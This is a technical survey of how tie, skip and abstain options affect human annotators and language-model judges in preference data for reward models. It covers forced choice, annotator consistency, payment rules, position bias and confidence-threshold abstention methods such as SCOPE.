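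Dhar and Simonson found that letting people decline to choose weakened the compromise effect, strengthened the attraction effect, and reduced the relative share of an option that was average on everything. They argue that people pick a middling option as a safe way out of a hard choice, and that many of them decline instead when they can. A decoy makes the choice feel easy by giving people a reason to prefer the option that beats it, so the people who pick that option have less need to decline.

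Requiring people to choose can change which option wins. Suppose 40 of 100 people choose a bold option, 30 choose a safe one and 30 decline. If the people who declined split in the same proportions as the others when they have to choose, the bold option wins by about 57 to 43. If they all take the safe option, that option wins by 60 to 40.

Both effects need at least three options, so they can't arise directly when an annotator compares two responses. They might matter when annotators rank several at once, but the attraction effect may be weak even then, because chatbot responses are unlike the simple numerical options that usually produce it. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, knew of only five studies that had found it without using highly stylized options, such as products reduced to a price and a quality score. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential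 Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, likewise describe it as robust for numerical options and much rarer otherwise.

*Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) offers a closer parallel to removing a tie button. Its six studies examined what happens when people lose a neutral answer and must choose a side. Removing the neutral answer favored whichever option was better on the more important attribute. It also affected judgments of options with strong good and bad points more than judgments of options that were average on everything.

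If annotators care more about safety than brevity, a forced choice between the rice answers may favor A, with its two-hour limit, even among annotators who would have called a tie. A developer might want safety to settle close cases, but a reward model might learn to give safety details more weight than annotators do when they can call a tie.

Researchers can collect both forced and unforced answers from the same people. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, describe a dual response design in which people first choose among the available options and then answer again with a no-choice option. This shows both which option they favor and whether they would take it. Penn, Hu and Cox (2019), in *The Effect of Forced Choice with Constant Choice Experiment Complexity*, used this design to study visits to Hawaiian beaches and found that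 estimates of how much people would pay differed between the forced and unforced answers.

An annotation form could ask "Which is better?" and then "Would you have called it a tie?" This would record any faint preference and mark it as faint. The order probably matters, since some people will stand by a choice they have just made. Putting the opt-out first has a different drawback. Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that a no-choice option affects how people decide even if they don't select it. This is a problem for the identifiability proofs, which assume that an abstention option reveals judges' answers without changing them.

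### Do paid annotators give non-attitudes?

There seem to be few, if any, published experiments that randomly offer only some annotators a tie or skip option. Without that direct evidence, the next best comes from checking whether annotators give the same answer twice.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort annotators' responses into non-attitudes and three other types. Annotators assemble constructed preferences on the spot from whatever seems salient, so these may change with the wording or the occasion. Measurement artifacts come from a failure of the task, such as a misread question. Genuine preferences reflect the annotator's real values or tastes, though even these may not be fully settled.

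The team proposes four consistency tests to tell them apart. Annotators should give similar answers when they see an item again, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, when the order of presentation changes, and when different items raise the same issue of values. None of these tests detects an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the developer didn't intend.

The team applied versions of these tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the responses out of 100. When the same person scored two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (about 20%). The team classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. One person had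 scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The team selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so they don't show that 57% of all PRISM scores are non-attitudes. The classification also relied partly on content. A changed score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude, on the grounds that greetings give people nothing to have a preference about. But PRISM participants saw several models' replies to their opening message together, so at least some of these changes may reflect a real preference, such as scoring an ordinary greeting lower when it appears next to a warmer one.

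The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, many of them borderline, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

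It's debatable whether those two requests mean the same thing, as the first sounds more like sabotage. The whole group rated the first request about 15 points higher on average, while the averages within each of the other two pairs were almost identical. Wording alone may have caused that gap, but annotators may also have noticed a difference that the team didn't.

According to the paper, removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points. It measures each annotator's inconsistency as the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, divided by the variance expected if their ratings were grouped at random.

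The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13.2 points. Dropping either half would move the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure probably combines two results from a simulation in the paper's appendix, which drew five annotators at a time and compared their majority verdicts. Using only the consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts. Some of the 17 changes might also have happened with a random half of the annotators, since many of the prompts were chosen to be borderline.

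A deeper problem is that the ratio may penalize annotators for making distinctions. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at different levels of harm, so a careful annotator should give different ratings within a theme. Someone who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and a stalking request at 90 will have a higher variance within that theme than someone who rates everything about privacy at 80. The same effect could help explain why the "consistent" annotators seem stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

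The repeated PRISM items are better evidence because the same person gave different scores to the same text. They show that some scores are unstable, but not how many of the people who gave them would have declined to answer, since researchers did not randomly vary whether people could opt out in either dataset. The team recommends offering "unsure" or "cannot judge" and tracking how often annotators use it.

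### Are two concrete texts easier to judge?

One objection is that comparing two texts is easier than having an opinion on the estate tax, because both responses are on the screen and the annotator doesn't need to remember anything or predict what a law would do. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for pairs with a clear difference in quality, but think non-attitudes are more likely when annotators judge qualities such as political neutrality or emotional support.

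The little evidence available suggests that people often change their preferences even when they compare concrete texts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, participants compared two responses on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, while two independent coin flips would agree half the time. Answers of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the team tested its models only on pairs in which participants had called one response "much better".

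Ten people is a small sample, and preferences about how much a chatbot should draw on a user's personal history may be less stable than preferences about factual accuracy. The result still fits Dhar's findings on shoppers, since people had the most trouble when the options were close. It also suggests that a graded comparison can partly replace an opt-out, if annotators use "slightly better" for choices they aren't sure they would repeat.

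Measuring this doesn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and getting at least 15 to 20 repeats from each person. At 50 cents per annotation, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations would cost $250.

### Paying people to skip honestly

Annotators also differ from most survey respondents because their pay can depend on how they answer. If a skipped comparison pays nothing, an annotator with no preference earns more by guessing. If it pays as much as a completed one, skipping everything is the fastest way to earn money. The WebGPT team's suspicion that its judges overused their flags is hard to assess without knowing which of these incentives the judges faced.

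Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule for this problem in *Double or Nothing* (2015). The employer includes some questions whose answers it already knows, without telling workers which ones. Each worker starts with a small bonus. A correct answer to one of these questions multiplies the bonus, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and a skip leaves it unchanged.

The multiplier sets how confident a worker should be before answering. Suppose the employer wants answers only from workers who are more than 75% sure, and so multiplies the bonus by 1/0.75, or about 1.33, for each correct answer. A worker whose chance of being right is p can expect p/0.75 times the current bonus by answering, and keeps the current bonus by skipping. Answering therefore pays more only if p is above 0.75. Despite the paper's title, doubling the bonus wouldn't discourage guessing between two options, because a pure guess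 is right half the time and would have the same expected value as skipping.

Shah and Zhou proved that no other rule gives workers the right incentives while paying the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted test question wrong. In preliminary experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell significantly for the same cost or less. The proof assumes that workers maximize their expected pay. But many people would rather keep a sure bonus than risk all of it, so they would skip more often than the rule intends.

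The rule is harder to apply to preferences, because most comparisons have no known answer. A developer could include pairs in which one response has a planted factual error, and base pay only on those. This would reward annotators for skipping when they can't tell whether a claim is true. It would help much less with the rice answers, where both responses are sound and there may be no correct choice. Paying annotators for agreeing with each other would be worse, since people with no preference could earn more by guessing the majority's choice than by admitting they have none.

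## How language model judges use tie and abstain options

When a developer asks a language model judge to compare the rice answers, the prompt can offer "tie" or "can't tell" as options, and the judge may choose one. The developer can also ask twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and may find that the judge picks whichever answer comes first. Evaluators often record such a contradiction as a tie. The developer can also measure the judge's confidence and discard any verdict that falls below a set threshold. In the last two methods, the developer withholds the verdict, though the judge may have named a winner every time.

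### Options the judge can choose

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open-weight models 1,000 pairs of summaries to compare. In most of their experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have been better. Two people each checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The team tried three prompts, which produced very different numbers of ties per 1,000 pairs:

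| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria named first | Notes written before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 840 | 937 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 804 | 924 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 710 | 824 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 728 | 885 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0 | 735 | 897 |

The prompts also differ in ways other than whether they offer a tie. Under the direct prompt, the judge decides which summary is better overall. Under the criteria prompt, the judge must first consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under the notes prompt, the judge must write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, score each summary from 0 to 5 using only those notes, and add up the scores. Because these scores are coarse, some ties under the notes prompt may just be equal totals.

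It isn't clear whether the direct prompt offered a tie. Tapwal and colleagues write that this version of the judge could not abstain, but the prompt they print lists "Tie" as a possible verdict. If a tie wasn't available, we can't learn anything about the judges from the zeros. If it was, none of the five judges chose it on any of the 1,000 near-identical pairs, and naming four criteria was enough to make them choose it most of the time. That would resemble Dhar's finding that shoppers put off choosing more often after rating each feature.

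If the direct verdicts were forced choices, we can apply the check suggested earlier for human judges, using the ties from the criteria prompt. Splitting Zephyr's ties evenly predicts that the first summary would get 51% of the direct verdicts, and it did. The predictions are also close for Gemma (52% predicted, 54% actual) and Mistral (56% and 55%), but less so for Llama (51% and 47%) and Qwen (53% and 46%). It is therefore reasonable to model some judges as picking either summary with equal probability when nothing distinguishes the two summaries.

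The judges' use of ties stops being reasonable once they have an irrelevant cue. The team labeled one summary in each pair as written by a language model and the other as written by older summarizing software. With the direct prompt, Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr preferred the summary with the language model label in all 1,000 pairs. With the criteria prompt, ties fell from 710–840 to 76–215, although the summaries had not changed. Ties stayed common only with the notes prompt, at 825–925. A tie option doesn't protect against a bias that stops the judge from using it.

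These five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested eight much stronger ones on where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. The two versions in each pair had the same answer text and advertised the same product, but placed the advertisement differently. Judges answered six questions about each pair with A, B or "Tie". The prompt strongly encouraged ties, telling judges to choose "Tie" if the versions were equally good or similarly flawed, if the difference was minor, subjective or unclear, or if they were uncertain.

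The table shows the results when the advertisement had no "Sponsored" label. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changed when the versions swapped places.

| Judge | Ties on overall preference | Ties on helpfulness | Changed overall preference after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 23.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.3% | 62.5% | 22.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.8% | 84.6% | 26.2% |
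| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.5% | 56.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 91.1% | 32.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 52.0% | 42.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.1% | 79.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.4% | 37.9% | 44.8% |

No judge called more than 4.4% of pairs a tie on overall preference, but on helpfulness the tie rates ranged from 3% to 91%. The helpfulness question asked which version better preserved the usefulness of the text around the advertisement. That text was the same in both versions, so "Tie" is a sensible answer unless the interruption makes the text less useful. Most of the judges seem to have answered on this basis, but GPT-5.4 did not. A judge's tie rate therefore depends heavily on the question, so a single tie rate for a model would not be very informative.

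It is less clear whether judges call ties on the right pairs. Over all six questions, when the human annotator had called a tie, GPT-5.4 did too only 3% of the time. Gemini did so 38% of the time, roughly twice its rate of about 18% over all comparisons. But a judge could get a result like Gemini's without any skill at spotting close pairs. If people also call more ties on helpfulness than on other questions, a judge that called a tie on every helpfulness question and no others would do well on this measure.

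Gemini probably also overused the tie option on helpfulness. It called a tie on about 91% of those comparisons, but its answer matched the human one on only 36%. Even if all those matches were ties, and people also called a tie on the 9% where Gemini chose a side, the human tie rate would be about 45%, half of Gemini's.

Training can make a judge's use of ties more like people's. Ai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the human judgments with DPO. When the human had called a tie, they used "Tie" as the chosen answer and both "A" and "B" as rejected answers. After training, the share of human ties that the model also called ties rose from 22% to 53% with unlabeled advertisements and from 6% to 21% with labeled ones.

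Abstentions are rarer still in the one large test that counted them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges assess single responses against written criteria. Three inexpensive recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each made about 3,800 judgments on sets of responses that mostly used graded scales. They abstained 12, 29 and 24 times, or less than 1% of the time for each model.

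Most of these abstentions concerned one criterion, whether a chatbot recovers from its own errors, which the judges applied to just 25 dialogues. Luna abstained on 11 of them, Gemini on 20 and DeepSeek on 14. The question doesn't apply if the chatbot made no errors, and people who rated the same dialogues had answered "N/A" in 29 of 125 ratings, mostly with a note that there was no error. The judges therefore seem to have abstained on the right criterion, though more readily than people did. On everything else, the three judges abstained only 20 times between them, so they used the option mainly when a question didn't apply and hardly ever because they couldn't decide.

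The prompt partly explains this, since it instructed judges not to abstain merely because they were uncertain. Two further sets used yes-or-no criteria and offered a different option, "CANNOT_ASSESS", which was defined as insufficient evidence and marked "use rarely". Each of the three judges made 1,225 judgments and never chose it. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the two options differ in their wording, the type of scale and the responses judged, and that they did not test the effects of these differences separately. A cleaner test would use the same responses and change only the option's wording or its place in the list.

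Ai and colleagues told judges to choose "Tie" when uncertain, while Rao and Callison-Burch told judges not to abstain because of uncertainty. Yet when judging overall preference, Ai and colleagues' judges almost always chose one of the two responses. This is weak evidence, because one study had judges compare two responses and the other had them score one. But it suggests that instructions about uncertainty have little effect if a judge rarely treats its verdict as uncertain.

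### Contradictions under a position swap

Swapping the positions of two versions can reveal indecision that a tie option misses. GPT-5.4 called a tie on overall preference for only 0.6% of pairs, but changed its verdict on 23.3% when the versions were swapped. On average, the eight judges changed their verdicts on 33% of pairs with unlabeled advertisements and 25% with labeled ones. Since the judges called so few ties on this question, nearly all of these changes happened because a judge chose the same position both times, and so preferred a different version each time.

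"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" proposes a cautious rule for judges whose choices may depend on the order of the responses. The evaluator counts a win only if the judge prefers the same response in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. These ties depend on the judge's bias as well as on the responses. Suppose a judge rates answer A at 5.0 and answer B at 5.4, but adds a bonus of 0.5 to whichever comes second. With B second, B wins by 5.9 to 5.0. With A second, A wins by 5.5 to 5.4. The evaluator records a tie, although the judge rates B higher before the bonus. If the bonus were 0.2, the judge would choose B both times, and the evaluator would record a win for B.

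In this example, the evaluator records a tie whenever the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus. The bonus acts like the threshold in Luce's coffee example, except that it comes from the judge's bias instead of its ability to detect differences in quality. Ai and colleagues found such biases after accounting for where the advertisement was. On overall preference, six of the eight judges favored whichever version was shown second, and Llama 4 Maverick favored the first. When the advertisements were unlabeled, Gemini chose the first version in only 35% of the verdicts in which it named a winner. Changing judges can therefore sharply raise or lower the number of swap ties on the same responses.

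A judge can give the same verdict twice without having a preference. If it picks at random each time, it will choose the same response twice on about half the pairs, and those pairs will falsely appear to show a preference. GPT-5.4 may have come close to picking at random when asked which labeled advertisement it would be more likely to click. Its verdict changed on 52% of pairs, while it chose "Tie" on only 14%.

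Frequent ties can make a judge look more stable than it is. On helpfulness with unlabeled advertisements, Gemini's verdict changed on 12% of pairs, the lowest rate of any judge, but 91% of its verdicts were ties. A judge that always called a tie would never change its verdict, so a developer comparing judges on stability needs the tie rate alongside the swap results.

### Setting a confidence threshold

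Discarding all contradictory verdicts still treats the consistent ones as equally certain. A confidence threshold can be more selective, but only if the confidence measure is lower when the judge is more likely to be wrong.

A language model judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its verdict is correct, at least for the older open models tested in *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). The researchers asked four judges to state their confidence from 0 to 1, and measured how often a correct verdict came with higher confidence than a wrong one. The judges scored between 0.45 and 0.50 on three standard benchmarks, where chance would give 0.50. The probability that the same judges assigned to the letter of their chosen answer did much better, at 0.66 to 0.80. The weakness of stated confidence might help explain why judges rarely choose "Tie" when told to do so if uncertain.

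SCOPE builds on those probabilities, and works in five steps:

1. **Ask in both orders.** The prompt allows only "A" or "B". The method looks at the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters, and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the judge gives rice answer A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.30 when A comes second.
2. **Average the two.** This gives p = 0.60 for A. Since p is above one half, the verdict is A.
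3. **Compute the uncertainty.** The formula is s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. It is highest, at 0.69, when p is one half. For the rice answers it gives 0.67. A judge that gave A a probability of 0.95 in both orders would get 0.20.
4. **Set the cut-off.** The developer picks a target error rate, for example 10%, and collects pairs on which people have already chosen a winner. For each possible cut-off, the method accepts the verdicts whose uncertainty is no higher. It then subtracts 0.10 for each correct verdict and adds 0.90 for each wrong one. It keeps the highest cut-off for which the total is −1 or lower.
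5. **Judge new pairs.** The method accepts a new verdict if its uncertainty is no higher than the cut-off, and abstains otherwise.

A cut-off passes the test in the fourth step only if the number of wrong verdicts is at most a tenth of the number accepted, minus one. If a cut-off accepts 500 verdicts, no more than 49 can be wrong. A cut-off that accepts fewer than ten can't pass even if all its verdicts are right. If no cut-off passes, the method abstains on everything.

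The uncertainty score cannot show why a judge is unsure. A judge with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30 in the two orders has a strong position bias, while a judge with 0.60 in both has a weak but steady preference, yet both average 0.60. Still, for every judge and benchmark tested, the score separated right from wrong verdicts better than checking whether the verdicts in the two orders agreed.

SCOPE's best-known precursor, *Trust or Escalate* (2024) by Jung, Brahman and Choi, also uses human labels to set a confidence threshold that should guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. It estimates confidence by running the judge several times with different sets of example judgments and counting how often the runs agree. Verdicts below the threshold go to a stronger judge. When Badshah and colleagues tested this confidence measure on two of their judges, it took more computation than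 SCOPE's own measure and was worse at ranking wrong verdicts below correct ones.

### What the guarantee covers

Badshah and colleagues state SCOPE's guarantee as follows: the expected number of wrong verdicts accepted, divided by the expected number accepted, is at most the target if the pairs are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that new pairs come from the same mix as those used to set the cut-off. A policy's responses change during training, so a cut-off set at the start may not suit the pairs it produces later. The limit also applies to the average across all pairs, so an overall error rate of 10% could combine 3% on coding questions with 25% on emotional advice.

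The team left out every pair that people had called a tie, so the guarantee doesn't cover the pairs on which abstaining seems most appropriate. SCOPE also needs the probabilities of the two letters, which some commercial models don't provide. It takes the verdict from the first word of the judge's answer, so it doesn't directly suit a judge that reasons before deciding.

The proof also appears to have a gap, because it treats a new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs even after the method has chosen a cut-off to suit those pairs. If a judge is wrong on 12% of pairs at every level of confidence, no cut-off can bring its error rate down to a 10% target, so the method should abstain on everything. But the ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be right 28% of the time (0.88 to the tenth power), which is enough for a cut-off to pass. The method accepts new verdicts only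 when a cut-off passes by luck, and 12% of those verdicts will be wrong. That is above the target, even though the new pairs come from the same mix as the calibration pairs.

This matters most when the calibration set is small or the uncertainty score is uninformative. Neither was true in the team's tests, and the measured error rates are better evidence than the theorem. For each benchmark, the team randomly split 2,000 pairs in half, set the cut-off on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. With a target of 10%, the average error among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. Because these averages are so close to the target, the error rate probably exceeded 10% in a large minority of individual splits.

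The next table shows the share of verdicts that SCOPE accepted at the 10% target. The figures in brackets are the judges' error rates when they had to answer every question and saw each pair in only one order.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% (27%) | 59% (24%) | 43% (25%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% (25%) | 89% (15%) | 47% (22%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% (22%) | 98% (12%) | 55% (22%) |
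| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% (25%) | 94% (13%) | 58% (20%) |

This result is partly due to averaging the two orders, which reduced the error rate of Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench from 11.9% to 10.6% before any abstention, so the cut-off had to remove few additional errors. With a stricter target of 5%, SCOPE abstained far more often, accepting only 2% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 7% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

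### What abstaining gains and loses

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs. It is right 95% of the time on 800 of them and does no better than chance on the other 200. If it must answer every time, it gets 760 + 100 = 860 right, or 86%. If it abstains on exactly the 200 hard pairs, its accuracy on the rest is 95%. The table compares this with imperfect ways to abstain.

| Abstains on | Verdicts left | Right | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
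|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 860 | 86% | 720 |
| The 200 hard pairs | 800 | 760 | 95% | 720 |
| 100 hard and 100 easy pairs | 800 | 715 | 89% | 630 |
| 200 pairs at random | 800 | 688 | 86% | 576 |
| The 200 hard pairs and 300 easy ones | 500 | 475 | 95% | 450 |

The last column roughly measures how much signal remains, assuming a wrong label cancels out a right one. Abstaining on exactly the hard pairs loses no signal by this measure, because the 100 lucky guesses and 100 unlucky ones cancel out. It also removes noise and any bias that affects the guesses. A judge that abstains too readily can have the same 95% accuracy while losing more than a third of the signal. A developer therefore can't tell whether a judge abstains too often from its accuracy on accepted verdicts alone, and also needs to know the share accepted.

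Real thresholds also reject many verdicts that are better than guesses. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 81% of the Chatbot Arena pairs after averaging both orders. SCOPE accepted 58.3% of the model's verdicts, and 9.9% of those were wrong, so about 68% of the rejected verdicts were right. If the judge were equally accurate on the 200 hard pairs in the example, it would get 136 of them right, and abstaining on them would lower the number of right verdicts minus wrong ones from 792 to 720. That weak evidence might be useful for ranking two chatbots, but someone who needs each label to be right would prefer to drop it.

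Abstention also changes which pairs remain. Suppose a developer builds a training set from equal numbers of MT-Bench and RewardBench pairs, sets a 10% cut-off for each benchmark, and uses Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. SCOPE would keep about 50% of the MT-Bench pairs and 98% of the RewardBench pairs, so RewardBench would make up about two thirds of the result. Discarding ties can have a larger effect. If a developer collected Gemini's verdicts on unlabeled advertisements and discarded the ties, 98% of the verdicts on overall preference would remain, but only 9% of those on helpfulness. A reward model trained on the remaining verdicts would learn little about helpfulness, and only from the few pairs that Gemini did not call a tie.

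A developer can keep the rejected pairs by sending them to another judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and cost far less than the language models. The classifiers judged every response against its criteria, and a language model replaced their least confident verdicts. This usually saved money, but with the three inexpensive language models as the second judge, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the team used the correct answers to choose the confidence cut-off.

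One reason was that the judges made the same mistakes. The team took 84 of the errors that Jev was most confident about and checked the three language models' verdicts on each. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer, about twice as many as would be expected if the errors were independent. Because Jev was so confident, no confidence threshold would have sent these cases to a second judge, which would rarely have corrected them anyway.

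People could judge the rejected pairs instead, but that would reduce the savings from using a model judge. With Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena, a developer would need human judgments on about 417 of every 1,000 pairs, including many of the pairs that people also find hardest to judge.

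## Scoring one response at a time versus comparing two

Most of the judges in the last section saw two responses side by side. When a judge scores each response alone and the higher score wins, a tie means only that both got the same score. If both rice answers score 4, a judge that could use decimals might have given A 4.4 and B 3.6.

How often scores tie depends on how the judge distributes them. For two unrelated responses, the chance of a tie is found by squaring the share of responses that get each score and adding the results. A judge that uses all five points of a scale equally often would tie 5 × 0.2² = 20% of pairs. A judge that gives 50% of responses a 4, 40% a 5 and 10% a 3 would tie 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 42%. Responses to the same prompt also tend to be similar in quality, which raises the rate further.

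Language model judges tend to give scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open-weight judges score two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. Some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, the two responses tied in 43% to 69% of pairs, depending on the judge.

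Moving from a five-point scale to a ten-point one cut the tie rate from 53% to 36%, averaged over the 12 judges. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by 9.4 percentage points and disagreement by 8.2, so the extra decisions were only slightly better than chance. Random variation may explain much of this, because the team sampled the judges' answers, and even the most consistent judge gave its most common score less than 80% of the time.

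### The same pairs, scored and compared

If a judge gives two responses the same score but prefers one of them, asking it to compare the two should reveal that preference. Landesberg (2026) tested this with GPT-5 in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a study of best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest.

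GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. It used only about 20 different scores, but that alone would cause few ties, since only 5% of unrelated pairs would tie if those scores were equally common. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in scores, which left little to separate the responses to any one prompt.

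The usual check on a judge, its correlation with reference scores across all prompts and responses, can miss this problem. GPT-5's correlation was 0.47 on this check, which looks respectable, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. With ties broken at random, its scores picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random selection. Landesberg also reports "recovery", which is 0% for a judge that does no better than random and 100% for one that always finds the best response. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

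Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs and had the same version of GPT-5 compare the two responses directly, with A, B and "TIE" as options.

| Measure | From separate scores | From direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when the judge named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery when choosing from two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the scores had tied although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the two responses directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these ties and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the reference difference was small to 94.1% when it was large. In many of the tied pairs, then, GPT-5 could tell which response was better when it saw both.

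The scores and the reference both tied on about 520 pairs, but the published tie rates imply that GPT-5 still named a winner on at least 60% of those when comparing the responses directly. For every 1,000 pairs with tied scores, direct comparison therefore gave roughly 670 right verdicts, 185 wrong ones and at least 75 on pairs that the reference also tied.

"Right" here means agreeing with reference scores that Landesberg took from an earlier project and calls proxies for true quality. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one response was deliberately bad, which made both formats look better than they would on close pairs alone.

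The advantage of comparing is less clear with more than two responses. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six comparisons, which the developer then has to combine. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery was 51.3% with incomplete sets of comparisons and 20.7% with scores. But when Landesberg collected all six comparisons on smaller samples, scores did better. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons, and GPT-5's on 40 prompts was 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the scores. GPT-5's scores did much better here than in the main benchmark, which the format can't explain, so the small test must have differed in some other way, or luck played a large part.

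Other judges' scores can be much more useful than GPT-5's. In another test of choosing among four responses, on 500 prompts, recovery was 69.4% with GPT-5.2's scores, 47.7% with Claude Sonnet 4's and 18.6% with Llama-3.3-70B's.

### When a comparison magnifies the wrong difference

A judge that must choose between two responses of similar quality may decide based on something irrelevant. To test this, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, instructed a language model to make responses sound more assertive, elaborate or ingratiating without changing their content. Their judges were two small and two large open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

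In the first experiment, both responses to each prompt followed the same three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program confirmed this. The judges had to assess only whether the responses followed these instructions, so every pair should have been a tie. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7, 85% to 93% of pairs tied. When they compared the two responses directly, they declared a tie for only 2% to 7% of pairs, even though the judging prompt allowed ties and the team combined the results from both orders of presentation.

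In the second experiment, the team recorded which of two MT-Bench responses a judge preferred, rewrote the other, and asked the judge again. Judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when they compared the two, but only about 9% when they scored them separately. All three kinds of rewriting had about the same effect. Making the three lowest-ranked chatbots sound more assertive also raised them sharply in a ranking built from comparisons, but had less effect on one built from scores.

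Tripathi and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses amplifies subtle differences between them, including unimportant ones like tone. The coarse seven-point scale may also explain part of the result, because a small change, relevant or not, won't alter the score. A switch on MT-Bench may not be a mistake, because these responses have no known correct ranking and the rewriting model, OpenAI's o3-mini, may have improved some of the older chatbots' answers.

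A third experiment avoids both problems because one response really was worse. It broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions, and the team then made it sound more assertive. The two large judges became much less accurate when they compared the responses, especially if the worse one broke only one or two instructions, but their accuracy hardly changed when they scored each response separately. A coarse scale alone would not produce this result, since the scores reflected the broken instructions but not the tone. However, broken formatting rules are easy to count, and a judge may find it harder to score clarity or tact without a second response for comparison.

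These results are compatible with Landesberg's. In both studies, judges named a winner nearly every time they compared two responses. GPT-5 was usually right because most of the pairs it compared differed in quality, whereas the pairs in Tripathi and colleagues' first experiment had no relevant difference. In training, wrong or unfounded verdicts that consistently favor assertive responses would do more harm than random ones, as would a consistent preference for longer responses.

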